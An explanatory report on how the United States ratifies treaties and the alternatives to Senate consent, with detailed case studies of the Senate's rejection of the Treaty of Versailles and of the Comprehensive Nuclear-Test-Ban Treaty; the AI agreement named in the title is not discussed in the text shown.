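# United States treaty ratification and the alternatives to Senate consent, with the prospects for an AI agreement

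## How the United States makes international agreements

The United States makes international agreements in several ways, but its Constitution describes only one of them. Article II, section 2 gives the president power to make treaties with the "Advice and Consent" of the Senate, if two-thirds of the senators present agree. The House of Representatives has no vote. The other ways developed through practice. Presidents make some agreements with the approval of ordinary majorities in both houses of Congress and others on their own authority. They also make promises that are not legally binding. According to estimates gathered for Congress in *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan 2023), more than nine in ten of the country's binding agreements were made without the two-thirds vote.

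The choice of route determines whose votes a president needs, so it will matter for any agreement that limits the most advanced AI systems or opens them to inspection. The same law and procedure would apply to such an agreement as to older ones on arms, trade, climate and the sea, which provide most of the evidence on how it would fare.

### Why two-thirds, and why only the Senate

The two-thirds rule probably descends from the Articles of Confederation, the country's first constitution, under which a treaty needed the approval of nine of the thirteen states. In the mid-1780s Spain offered favourable trade terms if the Americans dropped their demand for access to the Mississippi through New Orleans. The northern states, which stood to gain most from the trade, had a majority in Congress but not nine votes, so the southern states were able to block the deal. The law professor Michael Ramsey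 describes the dispute in the Heritage Foundation's *The Treaty Clause* and thinks it encouraged the framers to keep a supermajority, although the records of the 1787 Convention do not show where the rule came from.

An August draft at the Convention gave the treaty power to the Senate alone. James Madison objected that the Senate represented only the states, and in September a committee gave the president a role and added the two-thirds requirement. James Wilson of Pennsylvania thought the supermajority would let a minority control the majority, and he wanted the House to vote as well. His motion to include the House lost by ten states to one. Elbridge Gerry's motion to require only a majority of the whole Senate failed by six states to five.

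The delegates had several reasons for leaving out the House. Roger Sherman of Connecticut argued that treaties needed secrecy and that the smaller chamber could keep it. The U.S. Senate's *Advice and Consent* notes that delegates from small states preferred a body in which every state counted equally. Alexander Hamilton, defending the clause in *The Federalist* No. 75, added that the House was too large and its membership too changeable to make treaties. The two-thirds requirement came from a worry that a bad treaty would be hard to undo. Congress could repeal a bad statute, but a treaty would still bind the country to foreign powers, which might treat a breach as a cause for war. Some opponents of the Constitution, especially in Virginia, thought two-thirds of the senators present was too lenient and asked for two-thirds of all senators, or three-quarters of those present.

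The House has a larger role in practice than the Treaty Clause suggests. The 1794 Jay Treaty with Britain needed money that only Congress could appropriate, so the House had to approve the funds. Many later treaties have needed implementing legislation, because American courts can apply a treaty directly only where its provisions are "self-executing".

### From negotiation to ratification

Many scholars believe the framers expected the Senate to advise during negotiations and to consent at the end. George Washington tried this once, on 22 August 1789, when he came to the Senate chamber with questions about treaties with Indian tribes. The senators referred the questions to a committee. "This defeats every purpose of my coming here!" he said, according to Annenberg Classroom's *Article II*. He soon stopped consulting the Senate in person, and his successors followed his example. The executive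 branch now negotiates treaties itself, though officials often consult senators privately before signing.

For most modern treaties, signing ends the negotiation but does not yet bind the country. The president sends the signed text to the Senate with supporting papers and sometimes with suggested conditions. Senate rules make the treaty secret on arrival, but senators usually lift the secrecy by unanimous consent the same day. The treaty goes to the Committee on Foreign Relations, which can report it to the full Senate favourably, unfavourably or without a recommendation. The committee can also do nothing, because no rule requires it to act. *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026), a guide by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff, describes the later stages in detail.

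A treaty that leaves committee goes onto the Senate's Executive Calendar, waits a day, and comes to the floor when the majority leader moves to take it up. Senators first consider the treaty's text, which they may amend. They then consider and vote on the resolution of ratification, which gives the Senate's consent along with any conditions. For uncontroversial treaties, they skip most of these steps by unanimous consent. In September 1973, senators agreed to count a single roll call as a separate vote on each of six treaties, according to *Treaties*, in Riddick's Senate Procedure, the Senate's manual of precedents.

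The president ratifies a treaty, though newspapers often report that the Senate does. To ratify, the president signs a formal instrument and either exchanges it with the other party or deposits it with the body the treaty names. The president may decline to do so even after the Senate has voted in favor. The treaty enters into force when enough countries have ratified it, and most treaties specify the number.

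Conditions are the part of "advice" that the Senate has kept. It first used them in 1795, when it consented to the Jay Treaty on condition that the parties suspend part of an article on trade with the West Indies. The Congressional Research Service's *Reservations, Understandings, Declarations, and Other Conditions to Treaties* (2022) sorts them by what they do:

- A **reservation** changes what the United States owes under the treaty without changing the text. In consenting to limits on incendiary weapons, the Senate reserved the right to use them where they would reduce civilian casualties.
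- An **understanding** fixes how the United States reads a vague term. For a convention on nuclear terrorism, the Senate recorded that "armed conflict" does not cover riots or isolated acts of violence.
- A **declaration** gives the Senate's view on a matter of policy, or specifies whether courts can apply the treaty directly.
- **Other conditions** mostly concern procedure at home, such as a duty on the president to certify facts or send reports to the Senate.

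A president can ratify a treaty only by accepting all the conditions the Senate has attached. Other governments can also accept or object to at least those conditions that are reservations, which international law defines by their substance, whatever they are called. A country that does not object within a year is treated as accepting the reservation. If it does object, usually the only result is that the affected provisions do not apply between it and the United States. But if a treaty makes sense only when every party carries out all of it, every party must accept the reservation. An arms limit among a few rivals might well be such a treaty. Amendments to the text cause even more difficulty, because the president must reopen negotiations. Senators have mostly proposed them for two-party treaties, where renegotiation is at least feasible.

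### Counting the votes

A treaty meets three different thresholds on its way through the Senate.

| Decision | Votes needed |
| --- | --- |
| Take up the treaty on the floor | Simple majority |
| Amend the text or attach a condition | Simple majority |
| End debate over opposition (cloture) | 60 of 100 senators |
| Consent to ratification | Two-thirds of senators present and voting |
| Postpone the treaty indefinitely | Two-thirds of senators present and voting |
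| Send the treaty back to the president | Simple majority |

If all 100 senators vote, the two-thirds needed for consent is 67 votes, so 34 senators, from as few as 17 states, can block a treaty. The Constitution counts only senators who are present, so absences can lower both numbers. If 96 vote, 64 are enough to consent and 33 can block. Senators who expect to miss a treaty vote sometimes "pair" with absent colleagues on the other side so that their absences cancel out. By custom, two supporters pair with one opponent.

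Cloture works differently. The 60 votes are a share of the whole Senate, whatever the attendance, as the Congressional Research Service's *Amending Senate Rules at the Start of a New Congress, 1953-1975* explains. A treaty with 67 firm supporters clears that bar with room to spare, so a filibuster, the practice of prolonging debate to prevent a vote, mainly costs it time. Even after cloture, debate can run for another 30 hours, and senators must deal with every pending amendment and reservation before the final vote. (If 88 or fewer senators were to vote, 60 would be the harder number to reach.)

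Ordinary bills usually need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, while a treaty needs 67 votes if all senators are present. Democrats will hold 56 seats from January 2027. On a party-line issue, assuming full attendance and no defectors, they would need four Republicans to end debate on a bill and eleven to approve a treaty. A Senate majority could in effect remove the 60-vote requirement, but *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?* (Greene, 2026) found Democrats split over whether to change the rule. Changing the treaty requirement would take a constitutional amendment.

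Because conditions need only a simple majority, 51 senators may attach a reservation that seems sensible to them but that the other country will never accept.

### Why a treaty can wait for decades

Unlike a bill, a treaty awaiting Senate consent does not expire when a two-year Congress ends. Under Senate Rule XXX, only the proceedings on it lapse. A treaty that the Senate Foreign Relations Committee never reported stays with the committee, and one that had reached the floor calendar goes back to the committee, which must report it again. The committee's web page *Convention No. 87 Concerning Freedom of Association* gives 27 August 1949 as the date of the last action on that international labour agreement, which the committee still listed in August 2026.

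The Senate must act to remove a pending treaty, and sometimes does so at the president's request. In 1937, 1947 and 1952 it returned many old treaties, some dating from 1910. Usually, though, treaties are left pending, because supporters who lack 67 votes would rather wait for a friendlier Senate than lose a vote, and opponents get what they want from inaction. The Senate sometimes approves a treaty after a long wait. President Truman submitted the Genocide Convention in 1949, and the Senate consented to it in 1986.

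The Senate can still consent to a treaty quickly. According to the U.S. Senate's *Treaties with Floor Status Actions in the Current Congress*, the protocols that admitted Finland and Sweden to NATO reached the Senate on 11 July 2022, left committee on 20 July and won consent by 95 votes to 1 on 3 August, 23 days after they arrived. Russia had invaded Ukraine five months earlier, and almost no one opposed the protocols. Few treaties have reached the Senate since. In August 2026, the newest entry in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Treaties* list was an agreement with the United Arab Emirates on legal assistance in criminal cases, dated January 2025.

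### What a signature commits a country to

The United States does not have to carry out the terms of a treaty it has signed but not ratified. It must still refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement that codifies the rules for agreements between states. For example, a state that has signed a treaty to return a painting need not return it before ratification, but must not destroy it. The duty is harder to apply to a treaty that limits a weapon or a technology, because it may be unclear whether a signatory that carries on as before is defeating the treaty's purpose.

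The duty lasts until the state makes clear that it does not intend to become a party. The Bush administration did this in a short letter to the United Nations in 2002 for the treaty that created the International Criminal Court. A president can therefore cancel a predecessor's signature without anyone else's approval.

The United States has signed the Vienna Convention but never ratified it. The executive branch generally treats the convention as a statement of customary law, meaning rules that bind states because states consistently follow them out of a sense of legal duty. But Mulligan quotes a contrary view from Stephen Rademaker, a former official, who told a 2016 Senate hearing on the nuclear test ban that, in the Senate's opinion, the convention departs from customary law in important respects.

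### The four routes

In international law, a "treaty" is any binding agreement between states, whatever a country's own constitution requires. American lawyers use the word only for agreements that go through the Senate under Article II, and call other binding agreements "executive agreements." The National Archives' *Locating Information on Historical Treaties in U.S. Senate Records* explains the difference to researchers and acknowledges that it can be confusing. The distinction has little effect on what the United States owes a foreign government, since both kinds of agreement are binding under international law.

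| Route | Who must approve | Binding internationally? | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Article II treaty | Two-thirds of senators present; the president then ratifies | Yes | Finland and Sweden's entry into NATO, 2022 |
| Congressional-executive agreement | Both houses of Congress, by an ordinary statute | Yes | US-Mexico-Canada trade agreement, 2020 |
| Sole executive agreement | The president alone | Yes | Vietnam peace agreement, 1973 |
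| Political commitment | No one outside the executive branch | No | Notes exchanged with El Salvador on detaining deportees, 2025 |

Congress can approve a **congressional-executive agreement** before or after it is negotiated. It passed a statute approving the finished trade agreement with Mexico and Canada. In the CLOUD Act of 2018, it gave advance permission for a class of agreements on sharing data with foreign governments. Congress gave such permission as early as 1792, when it let the postmaster general arrange the exchange of mail with other countries. Either way, the statute needs a majority in each house and, unless special rules limit debate, 60 senators to end a filibuster. Scholars dispute whether this route can replace the Article II treaty for every subject, and no court has settled the question.

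The State Department relies on statutes more than on any other authority for its executive agreements, yet some of the statutes it cites as permission never mention making agreements. For one agreement with Canada, it cited an existing treaty and a law that appropriated money for flood control on the Columbia River, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026). The Obama administration similarly argued that it needed no specific authorisation to sign an agreement on counterfeit goods, because existing law already let it carry out the terms. Critics reply that every agreement must rest on the Constitution, a ratified treaty or an act of Congress. In an essay for the Heritage Foundation, Ramsey finds general advance permission hard to reconcile with the Treaty Clause for important matters, because Congress never sees the text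 it is supposed to have approved.

Treaties can also authorise later executive agreements. The Supreme Court upheld an agreement with Japan on criminal jurisdiction over American troops partly because the Senate had approved a security treaty that provided for such agreements, and knew this one was coming. A broad treaty can therefore leave technical details to later agreements that do not each need the Senate's consent.

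A **sole executive agreement** rests on the president's own constitutional powers, such as the power to recognise foreign governments. The Supreme Court has also accepted that presidents may settle financial claims against other countries this way. Outside those areas the limits are unclear and depend partly on Congress. According to Mulligan, courts are more likely to uphold an agreement when Congress has tolerated the practice or stayed silent. When a president acts against the declared will of Congress, presidential authority is at its "lowest ebb", as Justice Robert Jackson wrote in a 1952 opinion, and an agreement would survive only if the president had exclusive authority over its subject.

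A **political commitment** creates no legal obligation, so it needs no approval, though breaking one can still have diplomatic consequences. American officials value these commitments for their speed and flexibility. Congress long had little information about them. Since 1972 the Case-Zablocki Act has required the State Department to send Congress the text of executive agreements, but the act did not cover non-binding instruments until it was amended in 2022. The department must now report every month on those that could significantly affect foreign policy, and on any others that the chair or senior minority member of either chamber's foreign affairs committee asks about in writing. Congress obtained the El Salvador notes after such a request. The law exempts non-binding instruments that the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies make under their own authorities,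 and some legal scholars suspect that there are many of these.

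## The Treaty of Versailles, rejected in 1919 and 1920

The Treaty of Versailles set the terms of peace between Germany and the Allies after the First World War. It opened with the Covenant of the League of Nations, a new organisation meant to prevent wars. President Woodrow Wilson negotiated the treaty in person in Paris and brought it to the Senate on 10 July 1919. Over the next eight months it failed four times on the Senate floor, and the United States never joined the League. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Senate Rejection of the Treaty of Versailles* reports that historians ranked the rejection as the country's fifth-worst foreign policy decision.

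Most senators were willing to ratify the treaty in some form, but they could not agree on which form. Wilson urged his party to vote against the version that came closest to passing.

### Four groups of senators

Republicans held 49 of the 96 seats, so Wilson, a Democrat, needed 17 Republican votes even if every Democrat supported him. He was still negotiating the treaty when Henry Cabot Lodge of Massachusetts, soon to be chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, drafted a resolution on 2 March 1919 against the League as it then stood. Thirty-nine Republicans signed it, according to the Bill of Rights Institute's *The Treaty of Versailles*, and 33 votes were enough to block a treaty in a full Senate.

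Wilson went back to Paris and asked for changes. In August he told Lodge's committee that the other governments had accepted every American suggestion (U.S. Senate, 1919). The suggestions concerned the right to leave the League, Congress's power over war and peace, domestic policy, and the Monroe Doctrine, the American policy of keeping European powers out of the Americas.

These changes satisfied few Republicans. Most Democrats, led by Gilbert Hitchcock of Nebraska, wanted the treaty as Wilson had signed it. Lodge and most Republicans would accept it only with strong reservations. Other senators wanted milder reservations. The press at the time described this group as mainly Republican, though *The Versailles Treaty Fight*, a history essay from Ohio State University's Origins, also counts more than a few Democrats among them. About a dozen "irreconcilables", led by the Republicans William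 Borah of Idaho and Hiram Johnson of California, opposed the treaty in any form.

The irreconcilables were too few to defeat the treaty alone. But because conditions need only a simple majority, the irreconcilables could help Lodge attach reservations and then vote against the treaty.

### What the reservations would have changed

Republicans on the committee first tried to amend the treaty's text. One amendment would have given the United States as many League votes as any member and its self-governing dominions had combined, which in practice meant the British Empire. It failed 38 to 40 on 27 October, according to *66th Congress > Senate > Vote 54* (1919) in the roll-call database Voteview. It was easier to win support for reservations, because they left the text unchanged.

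Lodge's resolution of ratification had fourteen reservations, which *The Senate and the League of Nations* (Lodge, 1919) lists in full. The second dealt with Article X of the League Covenant, under which members promised to respect one another's territory and independence and to preserve them against attack. Lodge thought this would oblige the United States to defend any member that was attacked, whether or not Congress wanted to. Under his reservation, the United States would assume no obligation to protect any other country's territory, or to use its armed forces under any article of the treaty, unless Congress voted to do so in the particular case.

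Several other reservations protected the powers of Congress. Congress would have to approve any American mandate (the administration of a former enemy territory on the League's behalf), provide by law for the appointment of delegates, and vote the money for League expenses. It could also give notice of withdrawal by concurrent resolution, which a president cannot veto. The Senate adopted the withdrawal reservation by 50 votes to 35, according to Voteview's roll call of 8 November. Lodge also excluded immigration, tariffs, the Monroe Doctrine and other subjects from the League's jurisdiction. If the United States joined a League plan to limit armaments, it could exceed the limits without permission whenever it was at war or threatened with invasion.

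The most awkward condition was that ratification would not take effect until at least three of the four main Allies (Britain, France, Italy and Japan) had accepted the reservations in an exchange of notes. The Senate approved this condition by 48 votes to 40 on 7 November, according to Voteview. But one of the reservations withheld American assent to Japan's gains in the Chinese province of Shantung. Joseph Robinson, a Democrat from Arkansas, told the Senate that Japan would certainly refuse this reservation and that Britain and France probably would too. He concluded that the condition's only purpose was to make ratification difficult.

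Borah thought the reservations did too little. He argued that once the American delegate on the League's Council had voted for action, Congress would keep only "the bare technical right to refuse" and would not dare to use it. He also pointed out that none of the reservations addressed Article XI, which let the League deal with any war or threat of war. He objected to membership itself, so no wording could have won his vote.

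### The votes

On 7 November Wilson asked Hitchcock how the treaty would do without reservations, and Hitchcock said it would not get even a simple majority. Wilson was astonished, according to a podcast transcript, The History of the Twentieth Century's *1919 The United States IV* (2020). He said he was willing to compromise, but that Lodge's reservations went too far. On 18 November he wrote to Hitchcock that Lodge's resolution amounted to "the nullification of the treaty" and that he hoped the treaty's supporters would vote against it. He expected that a "genuine resolution of ratification" could then follow.

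The Senate voted the next day. It had just used cloture for the first time, according to the U.S. Senate's *The Senate and the League of Nations*, a page about Lodge's later memoir. Lodge's resolution failed by 39 votes to 55. Senators agreed to reconsider it, but it failed again after Democrats spent several hours trying to win over the mild reservationists. The treaty without reservations then got 38 votes. Porter McCumber of North Dakota was the only Republican to support it, according to Utah Digital Newspapers' *Reject Peace Pact at Closing Session*, a press report from that month.

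| Vote | For | Against | Needed for two-thirds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 19 November 1919, with Lodge's reservations | 39 | 55 | 63 |
| The same resolution, reconsidered | 41 | 51 | 62 |
| 19 November 1919, without reservations | 38 | 53 | 61 |
| 19 March 1920, with revised reservations | 49 | 35 | 56 |

Few senators voted for both versions of the treaty. Judging by Papers Past's *Ratification Defeated*, a cable report in a New Zealand newspaper that compares the November and March votes, at most seven Democrats had backed Lodge's version. Counting McCumber, at most eight senators voted for both. At least 69 of the 96 therefore voted for the treaty in one form or the other that day, and 64 would have been enough in a full Senate. The treaty would have passed if the Democrats who wanted it had accepted Lodge's reservations, and Borah expected them to do so sooner or later.

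In January 1920 senators from both parties met to seek a compromise, and the Senate took the treaty up again. Senators agreed widely on some points, and the reservation on mandates passed by 68 votes to 4 on 26 February, according to Voteview's roll call. They also dropped the demand for the Allies' formal acceptance, which removed one of Robinson's main objections. They voted 38 to 36, against Lodge's wishes, to add a statement of sympathy for Irish self-government.

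Article X was still the main obstacle. According to a Papers Past report from early March, the treaty would probably pass if Wilson and Lodge could agree on a few words in a bipartisan reservation drafted by Hitchcock. Wilson would not agree, and in a letter to Hitchcock on 8 March he complained that others had misunderstood and misinterpreted the article (Wilson, 1920, *Text of Wilson's Letter Defining Treaty Stand*). He wrote that almost all the reservations he had heard proposed were in effect nullifications, and that he could not see the difference between "a nullifier and a mild nullifier" (also in Utah Digital Newspapers).

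On 19 March the revised resolution received 49 votes to 35, seven short of two-thirds. Republicans voted 28 to 12 in favour and Democrats 23 to 21 against. If seven of those 23 Democrats had changed sides, the resolution would have passed 56 to 28, with exactly two-thirds.

### Why it failed

Substantive objections to the League ruled out the treaty that Wilson wanted. In March the Senate adopted the reservation on Article X by 56 votes to 26, according to Voteview's roll call of 15 March, and confirmed it by 54 to 26 three days later, in a version that also covered economic measures, as Voteview's roll call of 18 March shows. Each time more than two-thirds of those voting were in favour, so a treaty without a firm limit on Article X probably had no chance. (At least seven of the 56 did not vote for the treaty itself four days later.)

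*The Versailles Treaty Fight* points out that Lodge's allies accepted League membership but disagreed with Wilson over its terms, and that even Borah and Johnson opposed the treaty as anti-imperialists. It would therefore be a mistake to call these objections isolationism. Nor can objections to the League explain why Lodge's own version failed in March, since most of the votes against it came from Democrats, and most of those Democrats wanted the United States in the League.

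Party rivalry explains the November vote better than the March one. In November, almost every senator backed his own side's version or none. The U.S. Capitol Visitor Center faults Wilson for failing to consult Lodge and the Republican Senate about the negotiations, and Robinson saw hostility to Wilson in almost every line of the reservations. But party loyalty was weakening by March, when nearly half the voting Democrats supported a Republican text and 12 Republicans voted against it. The treaty received ten more votes than in November.

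Wilson's refusal to accept Lodge's reservations seems to have been decisive. He had threatened not to ratify the treaty if the Senate approved it with those reservations, and about half the Democrats then voted with the irreconcilables. The Vandenberg Coalition, a foreign policy group, likewise judges in its essay *An Emerging Global Power* that a deal on Article X would probably have brought the United States into the League. Herbert Hoover, the future president, urged the administration in March to accept the reservations, although a year earlier he had warned Wilson against joining the commissions that the treaty set up.

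It is harder to judge how far illness explains Wilson's refusal. On 2 October 1919 he had a stroke that paralysed his left side and kept him in bed for several weeks. His wife and his doctor managed the presidency in his place, according to the medical history *Stricken Before Election*, and he never fully resumed his duties. His surprise at Hitchcock's count a month later suggests that he had lost touch with the Senate. Yet American Foreign Relations' *Congressional Power* rates his management of Congress in his first six years as the best since Thomas Jefferson's. But he had already insisted before the stroke that nobody could separate the Covenant from the peace treaty, and he objected on principle to changing Article X. A healthy Wilson might have bargained better, but he might still have refused the terms on offer.

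### Would a simple majority have been enough?

A majority rule would have changed the result of only one of the four votes, the one in March, when 58 percent of those voting supported the treaty. All three votes in November fell short of a majority, including the one on Wilson's preferred text.

Wilson could still have declined to ratify, however, and had made clear that he would. Robinson had defended his November vote by arguing that there was no use in approving the treaty on these terms if the president would never exchange ratifications on them. A different voting rule in March would therefore not have been enough on its own to bring the United States into the League.

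A better argument for the majority rule is that it would have changed the bargaining from the start. With 47 Democrats behind him, Wilson would have needed only two Republicans instead of 17, and McCumber was already willing to vote for the treaty without reservations. Wilson could perhaps have won the second with a mild reservation and ignored Lodge. This assumes that every Democrat would have stayed with him, which the March vote gives some reason to doubt. A majority rule would also have made it harder for Wilson to avoid blame, since he would have had to reject an approved treaty himself instead of leaving senators to defeat it. The two-thirds rule therefore probably made failure more likely, but it would not have been enough to cause it without Wilson's refusal.

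### The separate peace of 1921

The United States was still formally at war with Germany. Lodge had proposed a congressional declaration of peace right after the November votes, and Philander Knox, a Republican senator from Pennsylvania, introduced another in March. Hoover warned that month that the alternatives to ratification were another year of formal war or an "unthinkable" separate peace. The United States remained formally at war for more than another year and then made a separate peace.

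Wilson vetoed a peace resolution in May 1920. His Republican successor, Warren Harding, signed one on 2 July 1921, after it passed the House by 263 to 59 and the Senate by 38 to 19. As a joint resolution, it needed only simple majorities and the president's signature. It ended the war under American law and claimed for the United States the rights and advantages it would have had under the Versailles treaty.

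A resolution of Congress could not bind Germany to honour those claims, so Harding's government also negotiated a treaty. Germany agreed that the United States would have its rights under the Versailles treaty "notwithstanding the fact that such Treaty has not been ratified" (HistoryCentral, *Treaty Of Peace With Germany*). The new treaty did not make the United States a member of the League. The Senate approved it, along with separate peace treaties with Austria and Hungary (U.S. Capitol Visitor Center).

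## The nuclear test ban treaty, rejected in 1999

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" (quoted in Medalia, 2005, *Nuclear Testing and Comprehensive Test Ban*). The ban covers explosions of any size and has no end date. A 1963 treaty had left countries free to test underground. The new treaty provides for a worldwide network of monitoring stations and short-notice on-site inspections to detect cheating. President Bill Clinton signed it on 24 September 1996. The Senate rejected it on 13 October 1999, with 48 votes in favor and 51 against (Congressional Record, 1999). It was the first security treaty to fail in the Senate since the Treaty of Versailles, according to the Arms Control Association's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty; Clinton Vows to Continue Moratorium*.

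The treaty takes effect only when all 44 countries it names, including the United States, have ratified it. These countries had nuclear technology when it was drafted. By September 2026, 179 countries had ratified the treaty, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, but it was still not in force. India, North Korea and Pakistan have never signed it, and the United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified it. Because any one of the 44 can keep the treaty from taking effect, 34 American senators can do so by voting against it.

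### From committee to the floor

Clinton's letter sending the treaty to the Senate is dated 22 September 1997 (White House, *Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty*, 1997). Republicans held 55 seats, and Jesse Helms of North Carolina chaired the Foreign Relations Committee. Helms would not consider the treaty until Clinton had submitted two unrelated agreements, one on missile defence and one on climate, and it stayed in his committee for two years.

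Democrats tried to force the Senate to act on the treaty. *How The US Senate Rejected CTBT Ratification* (Kimball, 1999) gives a chronology by a supporter who helped run the campaign for ratification. On 20 July 1999 all 45 Democratic senators asked for hearings and a vote. In September Byron Dorgan of North Dakota threatened to hold up the Senate's routine business. On 22 September the Democratic leaders and Clinton's national security adviser agreed to propose a non-binding resolution calling for a vote by the end of March 2000. They discussed whether the Republican majority leader, Trent Lott, might respond by calling a vote at short notice, and thought it unlikely.

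The treaty's supporters did not know that Jon Kyl, a Republican from Arizona, had been canvassing his colleagues since the spring. By the end of September, 42 Republicans had promised to vote against the treaty, eight more than he needed. On 30 September Lott offered a vote on 7 October, after ten hours of debate. Democrats refused, and Helms told the Senate he was "absolutely astonished" (Congressional Record, 30 September). The next day Democrats accepted a slightly better offer of 14 hours of debate, one amendment for each side, and a vote as early as 12 October.

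The Democrats had several reasons to accept a deal that looked like a trap. They had demanded a vote so loudly that they could hardly refuse one. Kimball thought that if they did refuse, the treaty would probably not come up again until the middle of 2001, and some Democrats thought continued inaction would do as much damage as defeat. Joseph Biden of Delaware asked, "do you want to die with no one knowing who shot you". Some Democrats also expected a defeat to help them in the 2000 elections. White House staff advised against the deal because they thought winning over enough Republicans would take long negotiations.

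The two parties later disagreed about whether the Senate had considered the treaty properly. Tom Daschle, the Democratic leader, produced a list showing that the Foreign Relations Committee had spent 23 days on hearings for a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, 14 on the Chemical Weapons Convention and one on the test ban. Helms replied that three committees had held a total of seven hearings on the test ban, and that no recent arms treaty had received more time on the Senate floor.

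### The attempt to postpone

Within days of the deal, senators from both parties could see that the treaty would fail. Clinton wrote to the Senate on 11 October to ask for a delay. Some Republican opponents wanted him to promise in writing not to seek another vote during his presidency, but he refused. According to Kimball, the White House thought that events abroad might make ratification necessary before he left office.

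On 12 October, 62 senators, 24 of them Republicans, signed a letter in favour of postponing the vote until the next Congress, which would meet in 2001. But the Senate had scheduled the vote by unanimous consent, so any one senator could block a change to the schedule. Helms, Kyl and at least three others were determined to do so.

The Senate could also have avoided the vote by not returning to the treaty, which it had put aside to work on a farm spending bill. Returning required a simple majority, and on 13 October Lott's motion to do so passed by 55 votes to 45, with every Republican in favour. The motion would have failed if five of the 24 Republicans who had signed the letter had voted with the Democrats. But Republicans saw it as a test of Lott's control of the agenda, and John Warner of Virginia, who had organised the letter with a Democrat, said they should never have to challenge their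 own leader.

The Senate rejected the treaty that evening. Four Republicans voted for it with 44 Democrats, and the remaining Democrat, Robert Byrd of West Virginia, answered "present". Twenty of the Republicans who had asked for a delay voted against it. For a two-thirds majority, supporters would have needed Byrd and 18 of those 20, but according to the letter, Warner and another signer, Richard Lugar of Indiana, opposed the treaty. A delay would have spared Clinton a defeat, but would probably not have led to approval soon afterwards.

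### Reliable weapons without tests

The United States had last tested a nuclear weapon in September 1992. Since then its weapons laboratories had relied on a programme called stockpile stewardship, which uses data from about 1,000 past tests, computer simulations and "subcritical" experiments. In the experiments, scientists set off explosives around nuclear material without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction, then use computers to estimate what a full test would have shown.

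Warner argued that the most important new tools were at least five or six years away, and perhaps 20, while the weapons kept ageing. Biden answered that the programme was already working. He read out a 1997 letter from Siegfried Hecker, then director of the Los Alamos laboratory. Hecker wrote that his staff had found several problems since 1992 that they would once have settled with a nuclear test. They had dealt with these problems using calculations, non-nuclear experiments and old test data, and a second laboratory had checked the results (Congressional Record, 8 October).

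Both sides quoted the directors of the three weapons laboratories. After they testified on 7 October, Jeff Sessions, a Republican from Alabama, said they had been far less sure of the programme than its supporters claimed. The next day the directors said in a joint statement that there could "never be a guarantee" that the weapons would stay reliable indefinitely without tests, but that they were "confident" a fully funded programme could maintain the deterrent. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and four of his predecessors supported the treaty (Congressional Record, 12 October), while six former secretaries of defence opposed it. Henry Kissinger, a former secretary of state, wrote to Helms that the country should not go ahead with it while such doubts remained.

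Because the treaty was permanent, senators were being asked to trust a programme for decades when its own directors would not guarantee it. The programme has worked so far. By September 2026, the United States had gone 34 years without a nuclear test. This is good evidence that testing has not been essential in that time, although a president would also have had diplomatic reasons to avoid it.

### Detecting small tests

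Kissinger's letter also said that tests below a certain size could not be verified, and that a country could raise this limit by technical means. One such method is "decoupling", setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity to muffle the shock waves. Harry Reid of Nevada, who supported the treaty, conceded that monitors might miss very small or decoupled tests. Another senator complained that a country under inspection could declare areas of several square kilometres off-limits.

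Supporters replied that tests small enough to hide would have little military use. Reid expected that countries could still build crude bombs in secret but not sophisticated new ones. Clinton pointed out that without a treaty, other countries "can test without cheating and without limit" (Clinton (1999), in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*). Kissinger doubted that anyone could be sure small tests would stay unimportant when technology was changing so fast.

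The evidence since then is mixed. The Council on Foreign Relations counts North Korea as the only country to have exploded a nuclear device this century, most recently in 2017. But North Korea announced its tests, so they are little evidence of whether monitors would catch a hidden one. The United States now alleges that China tests in secret. If the allegation is true, Kissinger was right about detection, but it would still be unclear whether the tests gave China any real advantage. No one can demand an on-site inspection to check the allegation, because that right begins only when the treaty takes effect. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) reports on an American experiment meant to make secret tests easier to detect.

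### What the safeguards offered

Clinton had tried to answer these worries with six "safeguards", steps the United States would take on its own to limit the treaty's risks. The Joint Chiefs had first proposed safeguards of this kind to win over sceptics of the 1963 treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *1999 CTBT Safeguards*. The White House's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty Safeguards* (1997) has the full text. Under the first three, the government would continue stockpile stewardship, maintain modern laboratories that could attract good scientists, and stay able to resume testing. Under the next two, it would improve its monitoring of tests and its intelligence on foreign arsenals.

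The sixth, Safeguard F, covered the possibility of stewardship failing. If the secretaries of defence and energy could no longer certify a weapon they considered critical to the deterrent, the president would be prepared to withdraw from the treaty and test. The laboratory directors considered this safeguard very important. When a senator asked John Browne of Los Alamos whether he could rely on stewardship in place of testing, he said yes, provided that the funding continued and Safeguard F stayed in place.

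The safeguards persuaded few Republicans. Clinton had announced them in 1995, and they mostly described what the government was already doing, so senators would get little in return for voting for the treaty. In 2010, by contrast, promises of new money for the weapons laboratories helped New START through the Senate. Kissinger thought the right to withdraw was "more theoretical than practical", because presidents are reluctant to leave treaties, especially those with many members. The safeguards also could not make very small foreign tests detectable.

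There was also very little time to negotiate anything better. On 8 October Clinton cited the time needed to draft safeguards that could win the necessary votes (Dannheisser, 1999, *Key Senators Seek Agreement to Put Off CTBT Ratification Vote*). Each side was allowed only one amendment, which left almost no room for the kind of bargaining over conditions that had saved the Chemical Weapons Convention two years earlier.

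Before the treaty reached the Senate, the administration had dropped two terms that might have won over some moderate Republicans, though they would also have weakened the treaty. It had at first wanted to allow small tests. According to a Republican speech on the day of the vote, the Defense Department as late as 1995 would accept only a ban that permitted explosions of up to 500 tons. The administration had also wanted an option to leave the treaty after ten years. It dropped both terms after other countries objected.

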